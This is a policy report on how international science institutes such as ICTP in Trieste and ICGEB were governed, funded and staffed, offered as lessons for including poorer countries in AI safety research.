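# What international science institutes teach about including poorer states in AI safety research

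## What problem were these institutes built to solve?

Since the 1960s, governments, United Nations agencies and private foundations have set up research institutes to help scientists from poorer countries take part in frontier science. Their fields include physics, gene technology, crop breeding, insect biology and mathematics. Some are in rich countries and host visiting scientists, while others are in Africa, Asia or the Middle East. Many of their founders wanted to slow brain drain, the lasting loss of trained people from poorer to richer countries. One of the earliest is the International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP) in Trieste, Italy, which opened in 1964. According to *The tale of two peripheries* (De Greiff, 2002), a history of its founding, it was the first United Nations institution devoted entirely to scientific training and research, and the model for several later ones.

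### Salam in Lahore

The case for ICTP began with the experience of Abdus Salam (1926–1996), a Pakistani physicist who later shared a Nobel Prize. In 1951 he went home from Cambridge to teach mathematics in Lahore. Lewis (1980) recounts in *Abdus Salam* that he meant to found a school of research there but soon realized that he could not.

Salam wrote in *Aiding physicists in developing countries* (1978) that, in a country of 90 million people, he could talk to only one other physicist who had ever worked with Dirac's equations, the basis of the modern theory of the electron. The newest issues of the *Physical Review* he could get dated from just before the Second World War. Annual dues for the American Physical Society cost nearly a month's salary, and the one foreign conference he attended cost him a year's savings. According to an ICTP booklet on his life, the principal of his college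 told him to forget about research and offered him a choice of spare-time duties as treasurer, dormitory warden or president of the football club, and Salam chose the football club.

In 1954 he left for a lectureship at Cambridge. *A little bit of history* (Aguiar, 2015) quotes him as saying that if he had stayed much longer, he would have had to leave physics "through sheer intellectual isolation".

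Salam told that version when he argued for the centre, but it leaves out the persecution he faced. He belonged to the Ahmadiyya, a religious minority that many other Muslims reject, and in 1952 and 1953 a violent movement against it spread through his home province. The biographical entry *Salam, Muhammad Abdus (Abdussalam)* places his decision to leave after threats from rioters. Imperial College London's *Abdus Salam* gives both the stifled work and the persecution as causes. The difference matters for all his later proposals, because journals, colleagues and a few months abroad each year might have relieved his isolation but would have done nothing about the rioters.

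### The argument from isolation

In a 1960 banquet speech at a physics conference in Rochester, New York, John McCone, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, commended the idea of several nations building a particle accelerator together. Salam and a few colleagues discussed it afterwards and, as he recalled in *The International Center for Theoretical Physics* (1965), thought a modest theory institute funded by the United Nations would be a more practical start. That September he proposed the institute in Vienna as a Pakistani delegate to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy. His co-sponsors included West Germany and Japan as well as Afghanistan, Iraq, the Philippines and Thailand. Eleven delegations abstained, including Canada and the United Kingdom, and none voted against.

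The vote secured only a study. But the text delegates passed, the IAEA's *The Establishment of an International Center for Theoretical Physics* (1960), already contains the first half of Salam's five-step theory, and his own writings supply the rest.

1. Theoretical physics advances mainly through continuing contact between qualified people. It needs no laboratories or expensive apparatus.
2. In poorer countries such people are few and widely scattered, so the contact hardly exists.
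3. A physicist without contact falls behind, and must in the end give up either research or the country. Salam, in *Science and Scientists in Developing Countries*, called lack of contact "the biggest curse" of being a scientist in such a place.
4. If an institute guarantees regular contact in advance, the physicist can keep a post at home and still do research.
5. Those who stay teach the next generation, and in time form a community that can sustain itself.

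Salam's mechanism for the fourth step was the associateship. In the 1965 version, a physicist working in a developing country could come to Trieste for one to four months every year, at times he chose, just by sending a letter. Salam hoped this would persuade at least some "not to become exiles abroad". The terms had tightened by 1976. According to O'Neal, in *International Centre for Theoretical Physics, Trieste, Italy*, associates then held five-year appointments, with three visits of up to three months each, on condition that they remained and worked in their own country. The centre paid the fare and a modest daily allowance but, Salam noted, no salary.

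In 1978 Salam counted about 100 research physicists in Pakistan, a country of around 70 million, compared with nearly 30,000 members of the American Physical Society in a country with three times the population. Per head, that is a gap of roughly a hundred to one. Pakistan was by then one of the better cases. In some 60 other developing countries, he wrote, conditions were still as primitive as in Lahore in 1951, and many of them had no more than about ten physicists.

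The third step is the weakest. It assumes that isolation matters more than pay, the supply of research jobs, politics or personal safety in deciding whether a scientist emigrates, and Salam's own departure does not clearly support that. The fourth step is also doubtful, because three months in Trieste could help a physicist keep working at home or introduce him to people who would later offer him a job in Europe or America. We cannot tell from the theory alone whether visits would slow emigration or speed it up. O'Neal credited the associateships with a substantial reduction in brain drain, but he was an IAEA budget official, and he gave costs per visitor without counting the physicists who had stayed. Since associates had to promise to remain at home, the scheme may also have attracted people who would have stayed anyway.

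Salam did not think visits were enough. In 1978 he wrote that the real improvement had to come from within the countries, and that an outside centre could only help them towards self-reliance. This claim is more modest than the one people usually attribute to him, and easier to defend.

### Five goals that pull against each other

Besides keeping scientists at home, founders and funders have had five recurring goals for such institutes: doing frontier research, training individuals, building up institutions in poorer countries, giving those countries a voice in decisions, and producing useful products such as vaccines and better seed. Most institutes say they pursue several of these goals. *Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* restates ICTP's formal objectives, which are to foster advanced study in physics and mathematics, especially in developing countries, to offer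 scientists everywhere a place to meet, and to give visitors facilities for original research. These objectives do not include producing useful products or giving poorer countries a voice in decisions.

These goals soon came into conflict during the three years of argument between the first vote and the final approval. The IAEA's own Scientific Advisory Committee opposed the centre unanimously. Sir William Penney, the British nuclear scientist who wrote up its case, argued that high-energy theory had little immediate bearing on living standards in poor countries, and that fluid mechanics, solid-state theory or the use of computers would serve them better. If the aim was to train people, the committee held, fellowships at existing institutes and a few summer schools would do it for less money. It also doubted that leading scientists would keep coming to Trieste once the novelty had worn off,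 leaving a charity instead of a research centre. The physicist Isidor Rabi, a member of the committee, was ruder, telling the founders that a centre for underdeveloped countries would be "an underdeveloped centre". India, which had the largest scientific community in the developing world, made much the same case as the committee, though De Greiff attributes its opposition largely to the proposal being Pakistan's.

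Salam replied that theory was cheap and that Einstein in 1904 would have made a poor candidate for a fellowship in applied science. He also argued from fairness, since young scientists in poor countries felt the pull of fundamental questions as much as anyone else. Forty years later, Roederer (2006), in IAEA's *The House that Abdus Built*, still made the practical case that training in theory carries over to any other science. The pressure to do applied work persisted too. O'Neal reported suggestions in the 1970s that ICTP drop basic physics for subjects with immediate uses. By then ICTP had already added courses on solid-state physics and on the oceans and atmosphere.

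The choice of site created a different conflict between research and capacity-building. Denmark, Italy, Pakistan and Turkey bid to host the centre. In 1963 an expert panel judged that Copenhagen was the better place for theoretical physics but that Trieste had made the better financial offer, and Trieste won because of the money. Lahore and Ankara never had much of a chance. An institute in Lahore might have built up physics in Pakistan directly, but Salam himself wanted the centre in Europe, at least for its early years.

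Salam wanted physicists from poor countries to come to Trieste "as a matter of right", without owing it to a patron, but a right to come does not include a share in control. ICTP's *Governance* describes a steering committee on which Italy, the IAEA and UNESCO (the United Nations agency for education and science) each have a representative. No developing country has a seat there in its own name. By contrast, according to the International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology (ICGEB), also based in Trieste, the government of every member state has a seat on its board.

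### Seven institutes compared

The table compares these two with five others. "Formal owner" means whoever holds legal authority over the institute, who is often not the main funder.

| Institute | Founded | Place | Field | Formal owner | Main payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICTP | 1964 | Trieste, Italy | Theoretical physics, mathematics | Italy, the IAEA and UNESCO, by joint agreement | Italy |
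| ICGEB | 1983; independent from 1994 | Trieste, New Delhi, Cape Town | Gene technology | Its member states | Italy, then India and South Africa |
| CGIAR, a group of crop and farming research centres | 1971 | Centres in many countries, most of them developing | Agriculture | No single owner; the centres are separate legal bodies | Donor governments, development banks and foundations |
| CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | 1954 | Geneva, on the French border | Particle physics | Its member states, nearly all European | Member states, roughly by national income |
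| SESAME, a shared source of intense X-rays for research | 2004 | Allan, Jordan | Synchrotron light | Its member states, in and around the Middle East | Member states for running costs; outside donors for much of the equipment |
| icipe, the International Centre of Insect Physiology and Ecology | 1970 | Nairobi, Kenya | Insect science | Independent, under an international charter | Foreign governments and foundations |
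| AIMS, the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences | 2003 | Cape Town first, then other African cities | Mathematics | A non-profit network | Foundations and governments |

Some of these institutes took years to establish formally. ICGEB started in 1983 as a special project of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization. Twenty-six countries signed its statutes that year, but the statutes came into force only in 1994. It had 69 member states by May 2026, according to ICGEB's *Global Leadership in Biotechnology* (2026).

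At both Trieste institutes, the host state pays the largest share. Physics Today's *International Center for Theoretical Physics* (1963) reported that Italy would initially give ICTP $250,000 a year and a new building, while the IAEA would give at most $55,000 a year in fellowships and professorships. Relying on one funder is risky. When Italy stopped paying for ICGEB's New Delhi laboratory, the Indian government had to step in, Deccan Herald reported.

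CERN differs from the other institutes because European governments built it for themselves. This report includes it because it is the best-known case of countries sharing a machine that few of them could afford alone, and because poorer states have since joined it on reduced terms.

### The same question in AI

AI safety research aims to find, measure and reduce the harms AI systems can cause, from misuse to behaviour their makers did not intend. An AI safety institute is a government-backed body, whatever its official name, that tests AI models and researches their risks. Sometimes before the public can use a model, its staff try to make the model do dangerous things, such as helping with a cyberattack. They record how often it complies and whether its safeguards hold, then advise the government and sometimes the developer. Britain launched the first institute in November 2023, and its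 staff had tested five models by the middle of 2024, according to *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024). The institutes' legal powers vary widely, from the British institute, which could not regulate anyone, to the European Union's AI Office, which could enforce a statute.

The companies that build the most capable models are concentrated in very few countries, above all the United States and China. These are frontier states, and all other countries are non-frontier states. People in non-frontier states use the same models in schools, clinics and offices, and face the same fraud, faulty advice and automated hacking. But companies abroad, answerable to other governments, decide how to train a model, which safeguards to add and when to release it. In May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed the statement that set up a network of these institutes.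 All ten countries were rich, though Kenya had joined by the network's first meeting that November.

Countries may want to take part in this work for reasons other than fear. Mohanty and Bharadwaj stress diplomacy and trade in their case for an Indian institute. They argue that having its own testing body would let India keep its place in international talks on AI, and would make it easier for Indian companies to meet rules abroad and resist burdensome ones at home.

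People who want to bring more countries into AI safety research look to the older institutes because they offer the fullest record of governments trying something similar, in fields where a few rich countries held most of the expertise and equipment. ICTP, which was built for countries with hardly any specialists, is in some ways a closer match than CERN, although "a CERN for AI" has become the stock phrase in these discussions.

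## How was the Trieste physics centre governed, paid for and staffed?

ICTP is better documented than most institutes of its kind. It publishes yearly accounts, and UNESCO, one of its three owners, has it evaluated from time to time. In the latest review, *Evaluation of the Abdus Salam International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP)*, Perez, Blas and colleagues (2024) covered the years 2012 to 2023. They visited Trieste twice, interviewed staff, owners and partners, analysed 162,549 applications, and sent a questionnaire to 1,327 former students and fellows, 527 of whom replied.

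### One committee, three owners

The IAEA ran ICTP alone until 1970, when UNESCO joined it. Italy, the IAEA and UNESCO signed the current agreement in 1993, and UNESCO took over the administration at the start of 1996. ICTP is now a UNESCO Category 1 institute. It has to follow UNESCO's rules, but it draws up its own programme and budget, and it can accept money, spend it and build up reserves on its own authority.

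The steering committee's four members are ICTP's director and the three owners' representatives. It normally meets twice a year to set the budget and decide on the director's proposals for research and training. When the directorship falls vacant, it recommends candidates to the head of UNESCO.

According to ICTP's accounts for 2024, most of the committee's decisions need a two-thirds majority, so Italy can lose a vote on what ICTP does even though it provides most of the funding. But the committee cannot set a partner's contribution without that partner's consent, so it cannot make Italy pay more or make the two UN agencies cover a shortfall.

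A Scientific Council of thirteen researchers, several of them Nobel laureates, advises on the research. The owners' representatives do not sit on it. The director and senior staff write the strategic plans in consultation with the council, and the steering committee approves them. Perez and colleagues describe ICTP as "run by scientists and for scientists".

Most of the council's scientists work in rich countries. ICTP's annual report, *2025*, lists thirteen members, of whom twelve had posts at American or European institutions and one, Carolina Vera, worked in Buenos Aires. This counts employers, not birthplaces, and some of the twelve may know poorer countries well. But the council does little to make up for the lack of seats for developing countries on the steering committee.

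### Working under UNESCO's rules

Some of UNESCO's personnel and spending rules fit a research institute badly. In 2001 UNESCO controlled every senior appointment and made staff retire at 62. Roederer (2001) complained in *The Constant yet Ever-Changing Abdus Salam International Centre for Theoretical Physics* that the age limit made it extremely hard to attract experienced scientists to leading posts. Two of the centre's most senior group leaders had recently had to retire and accept one-year contracts without the usual benefits, and the director, Miguel Virasoro, was due to leave in 2002. Roederer was a senior adviser to ICTP and hardly neutral, but the cases are specific. The rule seems to have eased since, because the staff-benefit estimates in ICTP's *Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* use a retirement age of 65.

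Other difficulties have lasted longer. Perez and colleagues found that UNESCO's regulations did not suit activities unique to ICTP, such as taking up research grants or sending money to visiting scientists. UNESCO's audits in 2012 and 2016 found problems with allowances, contracts, purchasing and staff selection.

In return, ICTP's employees pay no Italian income tax on their salaries, and UNESCO provides free payroll, legal, computing and internal audit services. The evaluators thought the pay was competitive. Researchers get five-year contracts but cannot get permanent posts.

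UNESCO contributes much less to the science than the IAEA does. ICTP staff told the evaluators that their dealings with UNESCO were merely administrative, whereas they often run joint activities with the IAEA. The IAEA co-funds one of these, a two-year master's degree in medical physics, which 20 students from 18 countries completed in 2025.

### Who pays

Italy has always been the main contributor to ICTP's core funding, the money an institute may spend as it sees fit. In the table, Italy's share is its portion of the three partners' combined contributions.

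| Year | Italy | IAEA | UNESCO | Italy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 (planned) | $250,000 | up to $55,000 | not yet a partner | 82% |
| 2001 | $15.8m | $1.98m | $0.51m | 86% |
| 2022 | €20.59m | €2.15m | €0.40m | 89% |
| 2023 | €20.59m | €2.19m | €0.43m | 89% |
| 2024 | €20.59m | €2.30m | €0.68m | 87% |

Perez and colleagues put Italy's contribution at $47 million of a two-year budget of about $54 million for 2022–23, which is again 87%. Outside its core funding, Italy gave a further €6 million for maintenance in 2024 and lent ICTP buildings that would cost about €1.2 million a year to rent. Other donors gave ICTP some money earmarked for particular projects. Counting all of these, Italy supplied about 80% of the contributions ICTP received that year.

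This arrangement has made ICTP unusually stable. Its income was €46.5 million in 2012–13 and €46.4 million in 2022–23, and changed little in between. Because most of the Italian money is core funding, ICTP can offer five-year contracts and six-year visiting schemes without finding a new donor for each. Core funding also helps to explain the scientists' autonomy. Donors who pay for projects usually choose them, whereas the Italian government pays a lump sum and has one seat in four on the committee.

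ICTP's location in Trieste also helps it offer degree programmes. It cannot award degrees itself, so it runs joint programmes with the University of Trieste and with SISSA, a graduate school that grew up beside it, and those two institutions provide the accreditation. An institute in a city with few other research bodies would have to find another way to get its degrees accredited.

Italy's grant was €20,593,000 in each of 2022, 2023 and 2024, so it lost value as prices rose. Staff told Perez and colleagues that they were trying to keep up the same activities with less money in real terms. ICTP had already cut administrative posts, and some researchers said that paperwork was taking time from their research.

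Italy's funding would also be hard to replace. In 2024 the IAEA and UNESCO together paid ICTP just under €3 million, less than it would lose if Italy cut its grant by 15%. Italy could make such a cut by changing one line of its national budget.

ICTP's dependence on Italy's grant may also affect who benefits. Roederer thought it "both fair and strategically sound" for ICTP to pay special attention to its host. Between 2013 and 2023, Italians were the second-largest national group at its short courses, conferences and research visits, with 5,987 participants against 7,921 from India. Much of that may be because Italians live nearby, and it is hard to say how much, if any, is due to the grant.

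ICTP has started to look for other money. Leaving out Italy's maintenance grants, its earmarked income rose from about €2.5 million in 2022 to €4.1 million in 2024. In October 2025 it launched its first major fundraising campaign, with a target of €60 million, and had raised €32.6 million by the end of the year. ICTP said in a 2026 update that the campaign centres on a $15 million challenge grant from Simons Foundation International, an American philanthropy, to buy a guesthouse and turn it into a science complex. Most of the large gifts announced so far are for buildings. ICTP also wants an endowment for research and programmes, but salaries and visitors' costs still depend mainly on the Italian grant.

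The United States announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026. The 2024 accounts are too early to show any effect, but UNESCO provided only 3% of ICTP's core funding that year, so the direct loss could be small. ICTP could survive even if UNESCO stopped paying altogether.

The United States paid UNESCO no dues from late 2011 until it rejoined in 2023. UNESCO's funding for ICTP saw a fairly small decline, from about $1 million for each two-year period from 2012 to 2017 to $0.8 million for 2018–19 and $0.9 million for each of the next two two-year periods. In 2024, the first full year after the US rejoined, UNESCO's payment to ICTP rose by 59%. The timing suggests a link, though one year's rise could have other causes.

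ICTP is more exposed to UNESCO's overall financial health. UNESCO keeps ICTP's money in a common cash pool, and at the end of 2024, 82% of ICTP's total assets were held with UNESCO. ICTP considers this safe because UNESCO has plenty of cash. Prolonged pressure on UNESCO's budget could also affect the payroll, legal and audit work it now does for ICTP for free.

### Who works there

In 2024 ICTP had 161 staff, of whom 119 held fixed-term posts. Another 236 people a year, including research fellows, students and consultants, worked on other kinds of contract. The core research staff had 47 members in June 2024, of whom 22 were Italian, 19 came from elsewhere in Europe or from North America, and 6 came from the Global South (roughly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). Those 6 made up 13% of the core research staff, whereas about 70% of the scientists ICTP invites each year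 come from developing countries. Perez and colleagues noted the mismatch but did not explain it.

ICTP's directors have included a Pakistani, an Argentine and an Indian. According to Roederer, in 2001 an Iranian led the high-energy physics group, a Chinese physicist led condensed matter, an Argentine ran the microprocessor laboratory, and an Indian had until recently headed mathematics. A handful of group leaders should not be compared with a whole research staff, but ICTP could clearly recruit senior people from these countries when it wanted to.

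Hiring scientists from the countries it serves works against another of ICTP's aims. If a Nigerian physicist takes a long-term post in Trieste, ICTP's staff becomes more representative of those countries, but Nigeria loses a physicist. Temporary posts partly avoid this problem. In 2025 ICTP counted 148 researchers from 33 countries, including postdoctoral fellows, consultants and long-term visitors.

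Researchers at ICTP also do a lot of teaching and organising. Roederer reported that they spent up to half their time on courses and lectures, and ICTP planned 45 schools, conferences and workshops for 2001. With 47 core researchers, the centre is probably as short of staff time as it is of money.

### How the training schemes work

Most people who go to ICTP stay only briefly. Between 2013 and 2023 it admitted 53,050 participants to workshops, conferences and research visits, and 1,497 to its longer programmes. These programmes differ mainly in how firmly they tie the scientist to a job or university at home.

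Salam's Associates scheme ties scientists most closely to developing countries, since an associate must keep a regular academic post in one. Its terms have tightened a little more since the 1970s. By 2001, Roederer wrote, associates had to spread their three visits of up to 90 days over six years instead of five. Appointments now last three to six years and come in junior, regular and senior grades.

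Senior Associates, who are between 46 and 65, often use their contacts at ICTP to find support for their own institutes. Perez and colleagues concluded that the associates work as a cooperation network and not just as individual visitors. The evidence comes largely from discussions with the associates, whom the evaluators left out of the questionnaire. ICTP collects reports from them but does not systematically use these to measure what happens to their institutions.

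Some Senior Associates told the evaluators that they got more help with institution-building when their institutes could also join ICTP. Under this federation scheme, as Roederer described it, an institute in a developing country could send junior scientists to meetings in Trieste for up to 150 days in total and share the cost. The scheme could benefit a whole department, whereas an associateship helps one person.

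ICTP offers sandwich training to doctoral students, much as it offers associateships to established scientists. Students stay enrolled at a university in a developing country and can spend up to six months a year at ICTP during a four-year doctorate. They work with an adviser at their home university and, according to ICTP, a co-adviser at the host institute. Students who finish receive their degree from the home university and, ideally, have also made contacts abroad.

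Both schemes depend on a reasonably healthy university in the scientist's home country, which affects who gets in. A physicist in a country with no university posts in physics cannot become an associate, however isolated. Between 2012 and 2023 the schemes supported 366 scientists, of whom 198 (54%) came from India, Argentina, Iran and Brazil. The only African countries in the top ten were Nigeria, with 20, and Egypt, with 16.

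The Postgraduate Diploma starts earlier and has no such requirement. ICTP created it in 1991 for talented graduates who could not get advanced teaching at home. It is a demanding year of courses in physics, mathematics, earth science or quantitative biology. In August 2025, 43 students from 27 countries completed it, and by then 28 of them had places on master's or doctoral programmes in Europe, Asia or the United States. Staff told the evaluators that about three in four diploma students go on to doctorates at prestigious universities. The Diploma reaches students whom the other schemes cannot, but most of them then spend several more years abroad, so its effect on brain drain depends on what they do afterwards.

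ICTP also places experimental scientists in Italian laboratories for a few months to two years, which partly makes up for its own focus on theory.

ICTP also has lighter arrangements for groups. A research network links scientists in several developing countries who work on a common problem. One of the scientists coordinates the network, and ICTP pays only for travel. An Affiliated Centre is an institute or university department that one of ICTP's research sections chooses through an open call. It hosts summer schools, takes part in sandwich training and publishes jointly with ICTP's staff. ICTP had seven networks and eight Affiliated Centres in 2024. The centres take up more staff time than events in Trieste, so ICTP limits them to about one per research section.

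### Why did it succeed?

Perez and colleagues name ten reasons for ICTP's success:

- Salam's combination of excellence and training
- a faculty of top scientists
- the Associates scheme
- networks and partnerships
- a committed and generous host government
- a good fit with UNESCO's mission
- the IAEA's part in governance
- autonomy, with scientists in the governing bodies
- priority for developing countries
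- a busy calendar that makes Trieste a meeting place

We should be careful with this list because of who helped to shape it. UNESCO, which commissioned the evaluation, is one of ICTP's owners. An eight-member reference group advised on the method and commented on the draft. Three of its members were ICTP managers, including the director, and a fourth chaired the Scientific Council. The other four came from UNESCO, the IAEA and the Italian side of the steering committee. The group had no representatives of the partner institutes, former students or governments of developing countries. The heads of ICTP's research sections also suggested the institutes that the evaluators used to compare citation records, and ICTP did better than most of them.

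The evaluators nevertheless reported that ICTP measured its impact poorly, that its objectives lacked targets, and that nobody had properly defined its work on promoting science to governments. These criticisms are probably more reliable than the praise, since the reference group had little reason to want them.

The bigger problem is that the evaluators studied one successful institute, so they could show that it had these ten features but not which of them mattered. The case for the host government's support is the strongest, because the accounts confirm it and it is hard to see how ICTP could have run without the Italian grant. The case for autonomy is also good, since ICTP's research plans do come from its scientists.

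The fit with UNESCO is the least convincing. The same evaluators found that UNESCO took little part in ICTP's strategic planning and that participants knew little about it. UNESCO's administration has been useful, and its name may help ICTP gain access to governments, but that is a narrower claim than saying the two institutions fit well.

### Four attempts to copy it

ICTP's four partner institutes, in Brazil, Rwanda, China and Mexico, are a better test. Each was meant to do for its region what Trieste does for the world. They are independent, and each has its own steering committee, which includes an ICTP representative. UNESCO recognises them as Category 2 institutes, which are not legally part of UNESCO. ICTP's staff told the evaluators that two of the four had succeeded. Perez and colleagues do not name the two, but the institutes in Brazil and Rwanda are the most likely, because they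 were the only ones with formal ICTP agreements at the end of 2023.

Their own findings are clearly favourable only to the Brazilian institute. Based in São Paulo, it does good research, organises events for the region and runs its own associates scheme. ICTP has helped the Rwandan institute with teaching and conferences, but administrative problems have held it back. The Chinese institute does research but does not work with ICTP or centres in other countries. The Mexican institute, under the University of Chiapas, never became active enough to matter.

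The last two verdicts may be less reliable. The evaluators list the directors in Brazil and Rwanda among their interviewees but nobody from the Chinese or Mexican institutes, and the judgement on Mexico came from people at ICTP. Since then there has been at least some contact with China, where a Moroccan student who finished the Diploma in 2025 went on to do a doctorate.

All four institutes had UNESCO's recognition and the same model to follow, so neither can explain why Brazil's did so much better. ICTP's staff attributed the difference to the hosts' capacity and commitment, which the staff could not control. São Paulo State University and FAPESP, the state's research foundation, set up the Brazilian institute together, so it had the backing of a university and a funder from the start. A government that proposes a Category 2 institute commits to keeping it financially sustainable, but Perez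 and colleagues found that these institutes had serious trouble sustaining themselves financially.

This supports the view that a committed local funder matters most, although four cases are too few to settle it. Brazil also already had a large scientific community and was one of the main sources of associates. The Chinese case suggests that a host can pay for good research and still have no interest in serving its neighbours.

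Setting up a partner institute also takes ICTP far more time than its other kinds of cooperation. Its activities have stayed concentrated in Trieste, and the share held outside Italy fell from 27% in 2014 to 14% in 2024. Former students and associates asked for more events in their own regions, and the evaluators recommended a plan to provide them. ICTP accepted the recommendation but blamed the decline on a lack of funds.

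Online teaching might have been a cheaper way to reach people. ICTP held 71% of its activities online in 2021, during the pandemic, but only 3% in 2024. Perez and colleagues thought the centre had missed a chance to save money, although former students had told them they most valued the sense of belonging and the people they met in Trieste.

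## What happened when poorer states asked for a share of gene technology?

In the early 1980s, poorer countries asked for a part in genetic engineering, which alters an organism by changing its genes. The field needed costly laboratories, companies were already investing heavily in it, and a few rich countries had nearly all the expertise. Theoretical physics, by contrast, had been cheap to share, and few people had expected to make money from it. Of the institutes in this report, ICGEB is therefore the closest parallel to one for AI.

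Investors founded the first genetic engineering company, Genentech, in San Francisco in 1976. By 1983 human insulin made by engineered bacteria was on sale in the United States. American companies invested more than $1 billion in the new techniques that year, according to David McConnell's *Basic Ingredients Required for Capability Building in Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology*. Japan, West Germany, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and France came next, in that order. McConnell, a Dublin geneticist, helped to plan ICGEB and led the inspection of possible sites, so he was hardly neutral, but he had seen the laboratories he wrote about.

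### A centre or a network?

The idea for a UN centre came out of a meeting that the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) convened with three other bodies in Vienna in February 1981. Nine practising biologists discussed a paper by Saran Narang of Canada's National Research Council, who had concluded that people in developing countries knew "little if anything" about genetic engineering. He proposed a centre that would train scientists, work on poorer countries' research problems and share the results of its basic research with any interested country.

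UNIDO's consultants visited 16 countries and had a plan by October. The centre would have a director, 30 scientists and 30 technicians, and would train about 100 visiting scientists in five years. They expected it to cost $9.5 million to set up and $29 million to run for those five years, not counting land and buildings. Together, that is less than $8 million a year, or under 1% of what American companies alone invested in 1983.

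The consultants also considered a cheaper option, a network of existing laboratories. They rejected it because most developing countries had no laboratory that could contribute much, and McConnell thought leading scientists would not bother with a network. He understood that governments liked the idea because a network would spend money in their own countries, whereas a single centre might mostly benefit its host. These competing interests later caused most of the trouble over the site.

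In early 1983 McConnell's committee spent two and a half months visiting Sweden and the six countries then offering a site. In the four developing countries, Cuba, India, Pakistan and Thailand, it found only one laboratory, in Havana, with enough equipment, money and staff for molecular genetics. Some libraries had cancelled major journals because they could not pay for them. The visits were short, and in India the committee saw only a small proportion of the institutes, but McConnell thought it had seen some of the best in each country.

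Politicians were much keener on the proposed centre than the state of the laboratories might suggest. Heads of state received the committee in Cuba, Pakistan and Sweden, and McConnell thought some politicians expected far too much. He also saw governments setting up planning boards, building laboratories and sending students abroad, and he partly credited UNIDO's proposal. If he was right, the campaign for a centre did some good years before the centre had a laboratory.

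### Who came and who signed

Governments discussed the plan in Belgrade in December 1982 and met again in Madrid in September 1983 to adopt the statutes. The table shows what the main industrialised countries did, based on the participant lists and statements in UNIDO's *High-level Meeting on the Establishment of the International Centre* (1983) and *Ministerial-Level Plenipotentiary Meeting on the Establishment of the International Centre* (1983). The first six countries are the largest investors, in McConnell's order.

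| Country | Belgrade, 1982 | Madrid, 1983 | Position it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Absent | Absent | None |
| Japan | Absent | Absent | None |
| West Germany | Observer | Observer | Could not join the Belgrade consensus, having sent only an observer |
| United Kingdom | Observer | Absent | Did not rule out co-operating |
| Switzerland | Absent | Observer | None |
| France | Delegation | Absent | Preferred a light body to co-ordinate national work |
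| Netherlands | Delegation | Absent | Found the plan too ambitious; wanted more training and less basic research |
| Canada | Delegation | Delegation, did not sign | Would build a national centre instead |
| Sweden | Delegation | Delegation, did not sign | Offered some money, on conditions, but would not join yet |
| Belgium | Delegation | Delegation, did not sign | Offered a site; gave no reason for not signing |
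| Soviet Union | Delegation | Delegation, did not sign | Gave no reason for not signing |
| Italy | Observer | Signed | Offered a site |
| Spain | Delegation | Signed | Offered a site |
| Greece | Absent | Signed | None at Madrid |

None of the six countries that had invested most in the technology signed, and four of them sent nobody to Madrid. Most of the 25 states that signed there were developing countries, and Venezuela signed afterwards.

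The countries that gave reasons mostly objected to the size of the plan or had other uses for their money. Canada changed its mind between the Belgrade and Madrid meetings. In Belgrade its delegates said that six provinces would like to host the centre, and estimated that the first five years would cost $75–100 million. Even the lower figure was nearly twice UNIDO's estimate, although UNIDO had left out land and buildings. By the Madrid meeting, the Canadian government had decided to have its own biotechnology centre, which it said would be open to international co-operation.

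Sweden would have paid a million kronor a year for three years if other donors shared the cost. It regretted that only institutes in member states could be affiliated with ICGEB. It also wanted the centre to choose its scientific advisers on merit, whereas many developing countries wanted them spread fairly across regions.

None of these governments said that it wanted to keep the technology to itself, but we cannot rule that out, because governments seldom say so in public and the United States and Japan gave no reasons at all. At least one company supported the centre. Cetus, an American biotechnology firm, told the Belgrade meeting that industry strongly endorsed the centre and that the centre ought to be larger and better funded. It offered to co-operate but offered no money.

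American scientists took part even though their government did not. UNIDO's advisers included researchers from Cornell, Cold Spring Harbor and the University of Illinois. ICGEB's first overall director, Irwin Gunsalus, was a retired Illinois biochemist, and the first director of its New Delhi laboratory came from the University of California. Without the United States, the leading country, ICGEB had less money and political weight, but it could still draw on American expertise. This was easier because much of the knowledge was in universities, whereas a company can keep its unpublished work from outsiders even if its scientists want to share it.

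### The quarrel over the site

The Belgrade meeting had agreed that it was "most desirable" to put the centre in a developing country, provided the country could meet UNIDO's conditions and attract scientists. This wording suited everyone, because developing countries could cite the preference while Italy, Belgium and Spain could cite the conditions.

Eight countries were bidding by the Madrid meeting. Cuba had withdrawn in favour of India. Several bidders raised their offers during the talks. Italy doubled its offer to $40 million, with about a quarter of it for affiliated centres in developing countries. Thailand offered $19 million, Belgium $18.5 million and Spain an interest-free loan of $15 million. India offered $8 million for equipment, on top of land, buildings and staff.

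A negotiating group of seven countries looked for a compromise. It thought India and Thailand could each host the centre, but that wasting the European offers would be unwise. It reported no general support for splitting the centre between a developed and a developing country, and could not agree on a single site. Thailand's delegate called the result a "sad commentary of our time". The ministers adopted the statutes anyway and asked a committee of the signatories to choose the site by the end of January 1984.

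That November the committee agreed by consensus to plan for several locations, and invited seven governments to document their offers. In January it voted for two sites, Trieste and New Delhi. The delegations of Spain, Thailand and Tunisia left before the vote, and those of Egypt and Pakistan did not take part. In letters that UNIDO attached to its *Conclusions of the Preparatory Committee* (1984), all five governments complained that the committee had abandoned consensus. Egypt and Thailand added that nobody had applied scientific criteria to the two sites, and Tunisia said that nobody had compared the seven offers. Spain warned that it might cut its contribution to "a symbolic amount, if any" and develop its own national centre.

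UNIDO's *Plenipotentiary Meeting on the Establishment of the International Centre for Genetic Engineering* (1984) records that the full meeting reconvened in Vienna in April 1984. With no consensus in sight, Tunisia withdrew its own offer, by then worth $27.2 million. Venezuela then proposed a compromise that UNIDO's executive director had suggested earlier. Italy refused to accept it or even vote on it, and Venezuela withdrew it because the proposed host country did not agree.

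Of the 25 delegations present, 13 voted for Trieste and New Delhi as the two sites. Egypt, Pakistan and Sudan voted against, Iraq and Nigeria abstained, and seven delegations, including China, Indonesia and Thailand, did not take part. Spain had signed the statutes but came only as an observer. Ten states signed the protocol that fixed the sites. Egypt argued that the vote was invalid because only 12 delegates had brought full legal powers, and India replied that Egypt's delegate also lacked them.

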